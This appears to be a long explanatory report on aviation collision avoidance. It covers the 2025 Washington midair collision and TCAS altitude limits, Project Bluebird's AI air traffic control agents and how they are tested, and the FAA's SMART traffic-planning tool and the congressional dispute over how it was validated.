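TCAS II issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Below 400 feet on descent, it also stops announcing traffic advisories aloud and only displays them on the screen. The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" at 448 feet, 48 feet above that cutoff.

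The designers set the 1,000-foot limit to prevent nuisance alerts. Arriving jets pass over aircraft waiting to take off, and early versions of TCAS could not detect that these were on the ground, so they issued advisories to avoid them. Mode S transponders now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would allow a lower limit, but the NTSB found that nobody had changed it. Some limit still makes sense because a "descend" advisory at 400 feet would be dangerous, and a crew that breaks off a landing may climb into departing traffic.

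The traffic advisory came at about the right time. At a closing speed of about 200 knots, two aircraft 1 nautical mile apart are about 18 seconds from collision, close to the 20 seconds at which TCAS is designed to warn at that height. But the FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to recognise an approaching aircraft, decide what to do and manoeuvre. That left the crew about 6 seconds to find the helicopter, and the spoken warning did not include its direction. Investigators later gave airline crews the same warning at about the same point in a CRJ700 simulator, and one captain looked ahead and saw only the river.

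### What other equipment would have done

The NTSB used recorded positions to calculate when other systems would have warned the crews:

| Equipment | Aircraft | First warning before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II, as fitted | Jet | 19 seconds |
| ACAS Xa with its present altitude limits | Jet | About 27 seconds |
| Tablet app that the crew carried | Helicopter | 48 seconds, but inaudible |
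| ADS-B In with a traffic display | Jet | 59 seconds, and again at 35 |
| ACAS Xr, draft version | Helicopter | About 73 seconds |

The last figure comes from an FAA witness at the NTSB's hearing, as The Air Current, a trade publication, reported.

The ADS-B In system would have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", which gives a pilot a direction to search. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, because someone had entered a wrong setting in its transponder. The display would still have shown the helicopter, because FAA ground stations rebroadcast the positions of aircraft they track by radar. But the jet's owner could not have bought the equipment, because no approved ADS-B In product existed for the CRJ700.

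The helicopter's crew had tablets with an app that could show traffic. The app could have announced the jet 48 seconds before the collision, but the crew's helmets could not receive its sound. Other pilots in the unit told investigators that they did not look at the tablets on low flights along these routes, because flying took all their attention.

These warnings would have given the crews more time to look, but only a resolution advisory tells a pilot what to do. Lincoln Laboratory therefore simulated the encounter with lower altitude limits. It ran at least 100 versions for each set of equipment, varied the surveillance errors, and counted how many ended in an NMAC. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and obeyed resolution advisories after five seconds. TCAS II with its present limits thus had the same effect as no system at all, and we can read the results as risk ratios:

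- TCAS II on the jet, with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet: below 35%.
- ACAS Xa on the jet, with the same 300-foot limit: below 10%.
- ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with no change to the jet: below 50%.

The first two results differ because ACAS Xa has better logic and surveillance, so accuracy mattered once the system was allowed to act. But all three results come from a single encounter, so they do not show how many unnecessary advisories a 300-foot limit would cause on ordinary landings, or how reliably a crew would obey a "climb" advisory while lining up with a runway at night.

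The draft version of ACAS Xr also stops giving advisories below 200 feet, the maximum altitude on that part of Route 4. A helicopter that followed the route correctly would therefore have received none, and the system could have given advisories on the night of the accident only because the crew were flying too high. Lincoln Laboratory said that lowering the advisory cutoff to 100 feet would increase the benefit significantly.

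### The close encounters already on record

In March 2025 the NTSB published counts from existing flight data. Between October 2021 and December 2024, there were 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings at the airport. In 15,214 cases, about 13 a day, an airliner and a helicopter came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 cases, about one every two weeks, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The NTSB also found that helicopters had set off at least one TCAS resolution advisory a month, going back to 2011.

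As a rough calculation, if the miss distances in the 85 cases were spread evenly within those limits, a third would have been under 500 feet horizontally and half under 100 feet vertically, so about 14 would have been NMACs. At the usual estimate of about one collision for every ten NMACs, that gives one or two collisions in just over three years. The true risk was lower, because pilots who could see each other kept further apart. But even a tenth of that rate would mean a collision about every 23 years at one airport, compared with about one every nine years for all the world's jets.

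After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the approach to runway 33. The NTSB found no record of a reply. One member of the group remembered hearing that the route had to stay where it was for reasons of government continuity or security.

The group tried again in 2022. By then the FAA had a program called ARIA (Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment), which searches flight tracks for risky encounters. The controllers used its reports to pick three "hotspots" to mark on the helicopter chart, including the place where the accident later happened. The FAA's charting office did not add them because its rules allowed hotspots only for movements on the ground. The FAA could not produce records of the annual route reviews that its orders required.

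### Recommendations and a bill in Congress

In a statement to Congress, the NTSB (2026) counted 74 findings and 50 recommendations from the investigation. Of the recommendations, 33 were for the FAA. They ask it to:

- require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever aircraft must already broadcast their positions
- require ACAS X on new aircraft and fit it to existing ones that must carry TCAS
- study lower altitude limits for ACAS X, and adopt them if they prove safe
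- require ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports
- make the controllers' conflict alert reflect how serious a conflict is
- design helicopter routes so that they stay clear of the paths to and from runways.

The NTSB also asked the standards body RTCA to finish its standard for ACAS Xr, a collision avoidance system designed for the way helicopters fly. Most helicopters do not have TCAS. When the NTSB published its report in January 2026, the standard was still a draft and no manufacturer had hardware available. The history of ACAS Xa suggests that finishing the standard will not be enough to put the system into service. RTCA completed the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, but European regulators accepted it only in March 2025, and no aircraft yet used the system in service.

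Congress took up the ADS-B In recommendation. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025, and the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. The NTSB had compared the bills and found that the Senate's required ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already broadcast their positions, but the version of the House bill it analysed did not. On 7 December 2026, negotiators announced an agreement. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that the agreement would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031, including on private and military aircraft. Both chambers still have to vote on it.

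The agreement also limits the military's exemption from broadcasting positions. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), proficiency training flights would no longer qualify, so a flight like the helicopter's would have to broadcast. The bill is weaker than the NTSB's recommendations on ACAS X. It requires the FAA to write a plan for advancing the technology, and Walsh mentions no date by which aircraft must carry it.

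### Would better accuracy have helped?

TCAS II worked as designed. It detected the helicopter, estimated the remaining time well and followed its altitude limits. More accuracy within those limits would arguably have changed little. The ACAS Xa result supports this, since the newer system, with its present limits, would have given the crew eight more seconds of warning but still no instruction.

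Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who led work on a formal specification of TCAS II in the early 1990s, argues more generally in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety belongs to the whole system and depends on how its parts interact. An accident can therefore happen even when all the parts are reliable, meaning that each does what its specification requires. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software probably interpreted the jolt from the unfolding landing legs as touchdown and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software had each behaved as specified.

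Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Every controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a model of the situation, and accidents happen when these models are wrong or when controllers' actions conflict. At Washington, the instructor thought the jet was no threat, and the tower controller thought the instructor was watching the right aircraft. The Army's pilots thought the route kept them clear of airliners. Better altitude data in TCAS would not have corrected any of these beliefs.

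The NTSB's findings fit much of this. The first probable cause it lists is the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path, followed by the FAA's failure to review the route and act on warnings. The three layers of protection had also become much less independent than they looked. The route was designed with a gap of only 75 feet, visual separation relied on a pilot instead of the controller to keep the aircraft apart, and the last layer, the collision avoidance system, did not give instructions at such a low altitude. But some parts of the system did fail. The helicopter had poor radio reception, its crew did not keep visual separation, and the controller did not issue the required alerts. The NTSB lists the last two among the causes.

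The altitude limit is a part of the design that engineers can improve. In simulation, ACAS Xa reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90%, which is strong evidence that a lower limit could have helped in this encounter. The encounter model used to assess ACAS X has no encounters below 1,000 feet, but the FAA had recorded thousands of them at this airport alone that could have been used to improve it.

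The helicopter route is a problem for both parts of the reply. With helicopters passing under landing jets at the planned 75 feet, a system that worked down to 300 feet would probably have told crews to abandon many ordinary landings. The FAA would then have had to move the route, or crews would have learned to distrust the advisories. Controllers had already used the recorded data to find the dangerous spot, but they had no authority to change the route. In March 2025, six weeks after the accident, the FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts. The change needed no new equipment, and controllers had proposed something very similar after the near miss in 2013.

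## Project Bluebird: AI agents that do a controller's work

Conflict probes and alerts show controllers a problem and leave them to solve it. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, report that no system in operation chooses the instructions itself, despite five decades of research. The closest is ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype that relies on rules of thumb. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing AI agents to do this. Each agent is a program that monitors a sector, the block of airspace one controller handles, and tells each aircraft when to turn, climb or descend.

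The University of Exeter described the project as a £13.75 million collaboration that aimed to produce the first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. NATS's *Project Bluebird* page describes a more modest aim of agents that might one day advise controllers. An agent would do much the same calculation in either role, but if it only advises, a controller can reject a bad instruction before it reaches a pilot.

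### A simulator fitted to London's traffic

The agents work in a digital twin, a simulator that copies a real system and takes data from it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for the London Area Control Centre, which has 32 basic sectors. The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar tracks, flight plans and controllers' instructions, and can also take live data.

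Researchers choose one or more sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded or live tracks. Once an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the simulator calculates its motion from the agent's instructions. A simple program simulates the pilot, including possible delays and misunderstandings. The agent receives a wind forecast, but the simulator moves the aircraft using a different wind that the agent cannot see.

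The twin is probabilistic because the same instruction can produce many different climbs or descents. It uses the learned version of BADA described earlier, which samples an aircraft's thrust, drag and airspeed from patterns in past flights. An agent that practised with identical climbs might learn only those climbs and fail with real aircraft.

Pepper and colleagues tested the predictor on a week of traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for standard BADA. If it persisted, an error of that size would exceed the 1,000-foot vertical minimum in under two minutes, which is one reason an agent needs to allow for a range of possible paths.

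To check whether simulated descents varied as much as real ones, the researchers compared simulated descent times with those of real flights kept out of the training data. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.158, so at some point the share of aircraft that had finished descending differed by about 16 percentage points. Making the two sets match would require shifting the times in one set by an average of 32 seconds. Regulators have not set a limit for such gaps, so nobody can yet say whether 32 seconds is close enough.

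The twin also simplifies how traffic responds. Aircraft outside the agent's sector follow fixed tracks whatever the agent does, whereas a real neighbouring controller might turn an aircraft to help. The model is fitted to each aircraft type, but as of January 2026 it did not adjust to individual aircraft during flight.

### Rules, plans and learning by trial and error

The project had developed five agents by January 2026. Hawk, the rules-based agent, follows a decision tree that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and studying training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to their cruising levels sooner. Falcon, the optimisation agent, represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and altitudes. It repeatedly adjusts the plans to find ones that are safe and efficient and that deliver each aircraft to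 the next sector as agreed. Search-based agents compare possible sequences of instructions.

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error. After each action, the simulator gives the agent a numerical reward, and the agent gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Like ACAS X, this method models the problem as a Markov decision process, but the agent learns from simulated runs instead of calculating the value of every advisory in every state.

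In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Carvell, De Ath and colleagues trained agents to steer two Boeing 757s at 30,000 feet through an invented sector for half an hour. Every six seconds, the agent could turn one aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The results show that such an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its reward.

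The first version penalised distance from the centre of the route and gave bonuses for finishing well. The agent issued an average of 113 instructions per run, one every 16 seconds, and often alternated between left and right. A controller could not work like this, because each instruction takes up radio time and the pilot's attention.

The researchers then added a penalty that starts at 1 point after each instruction and fades to zero over ten steps, or one minute. A new instruction resets it to 1. Four turns in a row therefore add up to 8.5 penalty points before weighting, while four turns spaced a minute apart add up to 22. The agent learned to bunch its turns, and the average fell to 14.5 instructions. Another program then combined each bunch into a single instruction, such as "turn right 70 degrees", which reduced the average to 7.2.

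To keep the aircraft apart, the researchers added a safety penalty:

penalty = (1 − d ÷ 150) × e<sup>−(m ÷ 5)²</sup>

Here d is the present distance between the aircraft and m is the predicted distance at their closest point, both in nautical miles. For aircraft 60 miles apart, the penalty at every step is 0.6 points if they are on course to collide, 0.22 if they will miss by 5 miles, and 0.01 if they will miss by 10. This gives the agent an incentive to act long before the aircraft are close.

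A reward that penalised only actual losses of separation would be zero in all three cases. An agent with such a reward can score well with decisions that a controller would judge extremely unsafe, as long as the aircraft happen to stay separated. Carvell and colleagues point to this weakness in a deep reinforcement learning system that Vouros and colleagues published in 2022. That system was more realistic in other ways, since it handled several aircraft and could change their altitude, speed and direction.

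With the safety penalty, the 2026 agent had one loss of separation in 100 test runs. A second agent, which could choose turns of up to 90 degrees directly, had nine after the same amount of training. This supports the researchers' argument that fewer options make training easier, but the better agent was still far from operational standards. One failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%, and there were only two aircraft in the sector. Keeping the aircraft apart also took many more instructions. The agent issued an average of 81 per run, or about 41 per aircraft, while the researchers' target was fewer than 30 per aircraft.

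The test runs came from the same random process as the training runs, with the same type of aircraft at the same altitude, so they do not show how the agent would handle a third aircraft or a different mix of speeds. Carvell and colleagues trained a separate agent to climb and descend, and left combining turns, climbs and conflict avoidance for future work.

### The trainee controllers' exam

Counting losses of separation is a crude way to judge an agent, so the Bluebird researchers also gave Hawk and Falcon an exam for human trainees. New NATS controllers start with a five-month Basic course, which includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues recreated the exercises in the digital twin. Agents could practise on the training exercises but, like students, could not see the exam exercises in advance.

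Each agent controlled three half-hour exam exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report on each. A separate assessor then graded the agent "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory" in each area. A candidate has to be satisfactory in all of them to pass. The researchers left out two of the course's six areas. They did not grade communication because the agents send instructions directly to the simulator instead of speaking to pilots. They also did not grade human factors, which covers traits such as attitude to training and resilience after mistakes, and left the question of what these would mean for a machine to future work.

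| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk's developers used the first reports to improve it. In January, three aircraft had left the sector at the wrong altitude, and the assessor found that Hawk's plans didn't always account for the overall situation. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk spotted conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed altitude.

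Both agents failed on safety, although the assessor noted for each that separation had held throughout. The course requires a controller to *ensure* separation, meaning that the aircraft will stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions and the climb or wind differs from the forecast. Suppose one aircraft is climbing from 30,000 to 36,000 feet and in four minutes will cross the path of another, level at 34,000 feet. If it climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will have levelled off 2,000 feet above the other by then, but at 1,000 feet a minute it will be at the same altitude. A trainee should therefore clear it only to 33,000 feet until the two have passed.

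The assessor listed one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation, or about one fault every 13 minutes over 90 minutes of exercises. By the same calculation as for collisions, 90 minutes without a loss of separation shows with 95% confidence only that losses occur less than twice an hour. The instructors found a weakness that counting losses of separation over so short a period could not detect.

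In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic management trade body CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS gave a different explanation for the first failures. He blamed processing power rather than the agent's method. The researchers had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. This may explain that agent's weak long-term planning, but not why Hawk still failed on safety in August, when its planning passed.

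### Measuring good judgement

Engineers can check a neural network point by point against the ACAS X table, but no such table exists for good air traffic control. Hawk approximates a controller's judgement with rules, and a reinforcement learning agent approximates it with a reward formula, so the researchers need people to decide how good each approximation is.

The researchers tested whether instructors agree on grades. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded exercises, some by human trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64, clearly higher than when the researchers shuffled the grades at random. Instructors agreed about as much on agents as on humans. This makes the exam usable, but a single instructor's grade is uncertain, and a candidate near the pass mark could pass with one instructor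 and fail with another.

The twin added little error to the exam. The researchers replayed 46 recorded trainee runs of the three exam exercises in the twin, giving the same instructions at the same times. On average, aircraft ended up within about 0.3 nautical miles and 40 feet of their positions in the college's simulator. For the few aircraft with larger errors, the researchers checked by hand that the replay had not created or removed any conflicts.

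For *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked experienced controllers to comment aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon handle simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its next decision and showed Falcon's planned routes.

The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft as a threat to a slower one ahead, although it was only 12 knots faster and so gained only 1 nautical mile every five minutes. In another, the controllers couldn't understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own route. So Hawk was sometimes too cautious, though in the exam it had not been cautious enough. If the current version still has both faults, it needs to get better at recognising which aircraft pose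 a real risk, because making it more or less cautious overall would not fix both.

That narrower judgement may be easier to approximate. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) describes a program that identifies which aircraft are relevant to each other. For climbing or descending aircraft, it uses the twin to estimate a range of likely altitudes over the next few minutes. The researchers adjusted the program after feedback from controllers, then surveyed controllers on 50 new traffic samples to see how well it worked. The survey responses are closer to a list of correct answers, although they are still controllers' opinions.

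### Rare events and the supervisor

A simulator fitted to past traffic mostly produces common situations. Radio failures, aircraft entering a sector without permission, and sudden descents after a loss of cabin pressure are rare, and Pepper and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that researchers still had to create these scenarios by hand. An agent could perform well on millions of ordinary flights and still fail when an aircraft stops responding.

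Running more simulations would not solve this. The twin can simulate a single sector about 50 times faster than real time. To show with 95% confidence that an agent loses separation less than once in 100,000 hours, it would have to run for about 300,000 hours without a loss. That would take 6,000 hours of computing, or about a day on 250 computers, provided the agent could also make its decisions 50 times faster. But every simulated hour would depend on the same assumptions about aircraft, pilots and emergencies. Some agents may also plan with the twin's errors, because Pepper and colleagues offer them its predictor. If the predictor usually overestimates how fast a certain aircraft climbs, the agent's plan and the simulated aircraft will both be wrong in the same direction, and the plan will appear to work.

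A human controller could supervise the agent and take over when it fails, but would have to notice the failure in time. If an agent had issued the Embraer's descent clearance described earlier, there would have been less than 39 seconds for the supervisor to notice the mistake, choose a correction and give the instruction, and for the pilots to complete the manoeuvre.

Evidence from existing automation suggests that this would be difficult. Controllers did not respond to most of the en route conflict alerts that Allendoerfer and colleagues studied, usually with good reason, and the controller at Washington in 2025 had repeatedly heard similar alerts before the one that preceded the collision. These controllers were handling the traffic themselves. A supervisor would have more time to watch, but might know less about each aircraft's situation because they had made none of the decisions.

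The displays that Procter and colleagues tested could help, since a supervisor who can see an agent's plan can object before the agent acts on it. Falcon displayed complete plans, but the controllers found them a lot to interpret. The controllers also said they became more negative about an agent each time it repeated a mistake. That is a sensible response to a poor agent, but it doesn't show how closely people would watch one that was almost always right.

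The published exams tested the agents but did not test the people who would supervise them. The twin would allow researchers to test supervisors too, because controllers can take over individual aircraft during a run. Researchers could have an agent make a dangerous mistake after an hour of good work and measure how long controllers take to notice and correct it.

### Stages, limits and independent checks

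The project's defenders can reply that nobody is proposing to move an agent directly from the simulator to live control. The Basic course is only the first stage of a controller's training, and an agent that passed it would face harder exercises next. Aerospace America reported plans for an experiment in 2026 in which an agent would receive real-time data on aircraft. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a companion paper, examines how far to trust the twin, the simulator that such an experiment would use. The twin can take live traffic up to the edge of a sector and simulate the rest, so an agent could control simulated copies of live aircraft while human controllers handle the real ones. This would test the agent on current weather and traffic without risk to passengers. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) reported two awards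 for the project but did not mention a live trial.

NATS could also restrict an agent to conditions in which it has done well, such as one sector with a limited number of aircraft and no storms. These limits, called an operational design domain, make the evidence from testing more relevant. But a person has to take over each time traffic or weather goes outside them, probably when the sector is busiest. The agent would need to hand over while traffic was still manageable, so its limits would depend on forecasts as well as present conditions.

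Short-term conflict alerts and TCAS would still operate if the agent failed and would make the failure less deadly, but they cannot make up for an unsafe agent. Human controllers' work has to be safe enough without counting on these systems, and an agent that replaced a controller would presumably have to meet the same standard.

A more useful safeguard would be a separate program that checks each instruction before it goes to the pilot. Paielli proposed a similar check for human controllers, who would have to type in each altitude before saying it. An agent's instructions are already digital, so checking them would take no extra effort. The program could reject any clearance that didn't ensure separation. Issuing such clearances kept Hawk from passing. The program would need its own source of predictions, because if it used the agent's predictor, it would repeat the agent's errors.

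Regulators have not yet said how they would approve these systems. Pepper and colleagues say that air traffic management has no comprehensive guidance for digital twins, and that it is unclear whether authorities should assess a twin and its agents separately or together. They call certified use of AI agents in live operations a significant long-term challenge. In the shorter term, they expect the twin to help train human controllers, and agents running inside it to help test new routes and procedures.

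## Planning flights apart before departure: the FAA's SMART tool and drone traffic services

Bluebird's agents start work when an aircraft reaches their sector. Planners can act hours earlier, while the aircraft is still at the gate, by changing departure times and routes so that controllers have fewer aircraft to keep apart later. In September 2026 the FAA began planning with SMART, an AI tool that forecasts where traffic will build up and recommends changes. Each drone operator instead reserves a block of airspace for a set time and has to keep its drone inside.

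### What SMART recommends and who approves it

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. In June 2026 the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence, a software company, to build it and a larger program that will supply its data. The larger program will become the main system at the agency's national command centre, whose managers balance traffic against the capacity of airports and airspace, according to *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA press release announcing the choice. The contract runs for 12 years and is worth $875 million, according to Shepardson's Reuters report, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (2026). Palantir and Thales were also contenders, according to Travel Tomorrow.

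The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* explains that the agency and the airlines often plan from different data and on different timescales. They may not discover a clash between their plans until an aircraft is taxiing or already in the air. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, and forecasts where demand will exceed capacity. For example, if thunderstorms were expected to block the usual route south from Washington at 5 p.m., the tool might recommend that some flights leave ten minutes early and that others fly around to the west.

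Several people have to agree before anything changes. Pope (2026) reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. Hurt (2026) reports in *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* that the airline can then decline the new route. Controllers remain responsible for separation throughout, and the Department of Transportation says that SMART does not actively manage aircraft in flight.

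The FAA launched the tool on 21 September for flights at the three main airports around Washington. The agency expanded it to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October and to the airspace of all 22 en route centres on 10 November. In June officials had planned to start with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. Shepardson reported that the first task would be rescheduling flights cancelled because of bad weather.

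### Small savings so far

By 10 November, according to the FAA's first results, 180 flights had taken new routes that SMART helped to find. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that these flights were on average 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel each. The total saving was about 30 hours of flying. SMART helped reroute fewer than four flights a day over 50 days, out of more than 40,000 a day nationwide. Later in the rollout, the FAA's chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, told Hurt that the number of rerouted flights had passed 200 and that one reroute had saved an hour.

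Much of the activity seems to come on days of bad weather. Delta told Hurt that 29 of its flights in Atlanta accepted reroutes on 4 November alone, and that FAA facilities in the area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. That 86% acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations were good, or that busy managers approved them without much scrutiny. The savings are also hard to attribute to SMART, because an airline dispatcher might have found some of the same routes without it. A fair comparison would need similar flights on similar days without the tool.

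Air Space Intelligence has a longer record with airlines. Alaska Airlines has used its Flyways software since 2021 to suggest routes to dispatchers, who still make the decisions. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, reported the airline's estimate that Flyways saves tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because they imply a saving of at most about 100 gallons an hour, while the FAA's figures for SMART imply about 480. The manager who runs the airline's operations centre said dispatchers were sceptical at first but quickly changed their minds once they saw the results. Rose also noted doubts about whether a tool that helps one airline's dispatchers can work across all of American airspace, where a route that suits one airline may crowd out another.

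### The dispute over testing

Supporters argue that the present system reacts to problems that were foreseeable. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told an industry conference that none of the agency's facilities has a unified view of the whole national picture. Airlines for America, the main airline trade group, backed the project in June, and its chief executive said that people had talked about such a program for decades. The project could also improve safety, since controllers with fewer aircraft to handle have more time for each.

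On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to stop using SMART until it had explained how it tested the tool. Their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) contains at least 18 questions, including whether officials carried out and signed a formal safety risk evaluation and whether anyone skipped steps to meet the launch date. The lawmakers also asked which AI models the software uses, how the FAA checked their accuracy, and how well the models work in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage. They wrote that some frontline staff had heard of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all.

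Another group, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee, asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the tool. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*, reported their fear that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". That worry applies more to chatbots than to forecasting software, but the FAA could settle the matter by saying which models SMART uses. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace.

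The critics had a stronger argument about the timing of the national rollout. The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before extending it nationwide, but the FAA extended it to every centre after 50 days. The 90 days would have ended on 20 December. The FAA's announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. According to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received no substantive evidence of validation. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace, and mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA attributed the ground stop to a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART, which does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

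The controllers' union supported the idea before the launch, on condition that people remain in charge. "Humans will separate airplanes," said Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, in April. He said controllers had lacked a system to help manage the airspace before the day begins. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), he called new technology a "force multiplier" that would not compete with controllers for work. Some other unions warned that the modernisation should not cost human jobs.

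The lawmakers' letter cites research on automation bias, the tendency of overworked people to accept automated recommendations too readily. If SMART underestimated how many aircraft would reach a sector, or overestimated how many the staff there could handle, managers might send too many, and the controllers would have to keep them apart or hold them elsewhere. The four stages of approval help only if someone involved has the time and information to notice the mistake.

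The FAA could test SMART's forecasts far more easily than a collision avoidance system. A forecast of how many aircraft will enter a sector between 3 p.m. and 3.15 p.m. can be checked at 3.15 p.m., and 22 centres generate thousands of such forecasts every day. Staff could run the tool for a few months without acting on it, then compare its forecasts with the actual traffic and with the older system's forecasts. SMART has rerouted so few flights that its recommendations would hardly distort the comparison.

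### Removing a conflict two hours ahead

Duffy made a bolder claim in April. Travel Tomorrow quotes him as saying that existing software detects potential conflicts about 15 minutes ahead, whereas the new software would let a controller change one aircraft's path slightly and "deconflict it an hour and a half or two hours" beforehand. His comparison with a 15-minute warning suggests he meant two aircraft on course to lose separation, though he may partly have meant a clash between schedules, which is how other officials have used "conflict".

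The conflict probability formula described earlier gives a way to test this. Paielli and Erzberger's typical along-track error in cruise grows by 0.25 nautical miles a minute. If it kept growing at that rate for 120 minutes, each aircraft's error would have a standard deviation of 30 miles. For two aircraft at the same altitude whose paths cross at right angles at equal speed, with a cross-track error of 0.5 miles, the formula gives these chances of passing within 5 miles of each other:

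| Planned miss distance | 15 minutes ahead | 90 minutes ahead | 120 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nautical miles | 81% | 18% | 13% |
| 15 nautical miles | 0.4% | 14% | 12% |
| 30 nautical miles | under 0.1% | 7% | 8% |
| 60 nautical miles | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

Fifteen minutes ahead, the planned miss distance distinguishes dangerous pairs from safe ones very well. Two hours ahead, a pair planned to meet at the same point is hardly more likely to lose separation than a pair planned to miss by 15 miles. Changing the paths of 100 such pairs so that they are planned to miss by 15 miles would prevent only one or two losses of separation. About 87 of the 100 would have passed safely anyway.

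Futurism quotes Duffy as saying that the software could spot a problem 45 days ahead and move flights by five, seven or ten minutes. At 450 knots, delaying one of two aircraft on crossing paths by five minutes increases the planned miss distance from zero to about 27 miles and reduces the chance of losing separation from 13% to 9%. A ten-minute delay increases the distance to about 53 miles and reduces the chance to about 3%. But the delayed aircraft also reaches every other crossing ten minutes later, where it meets different traffic. If the traffic is equally dense throughout, the delay replaces one set of possible conflicts with another, and the total stays about the same.

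The figures are illustrative because they extend an error growth rate from the 1990s to six times the 20-minute range used earlier. The error may grow more slowly than this, since modern wind forecasts are better and their errors may partly cancel out over a long flight. If it grew half as fast, the first two chances in the last column would be 26% and 16%, which is still a weak basis for picking out a pair. The illustration also leaves out departure delays, which increase the error. Two hours before a possible conflict, many domestic flights have not taken off, and one that leaves ten minutes late will be 75 miles behind its plan, more than twice the 30-mile error assumed here. A controller may also change either aircraft's route or altitude during those two hours.

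SMART updates its forecasts through the day, so it could identify the pair more reliably as the time approaches. But by then the two-hour lead is gone, and the conflict probe already covers the last 20 minutes. Officials also mention ranges of weeks or months, but nobody can forecast the wind that far ahead. Flying Magazine's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026) quotes a Thales executive who said the FAA aims to predict conditions from six months to a few hours before a flight. Six months ahead, a program has only schedules and typical weather to work with.

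### Thinning out the crowd

The same errors do much less harm to a forecast of crowding. Thirty miles is four minutes of flying at 450 knots. If a program forecasts that 20 aircraft will enter a sector, evenly spread over 15 minutes, then with that error about 16 of them will arrive within the period, and aircraft from the periods on either side will replace some of the other four. The planner doesn't know exactly which aircraft will be there, but can be fairly sure that the sector will be busy.

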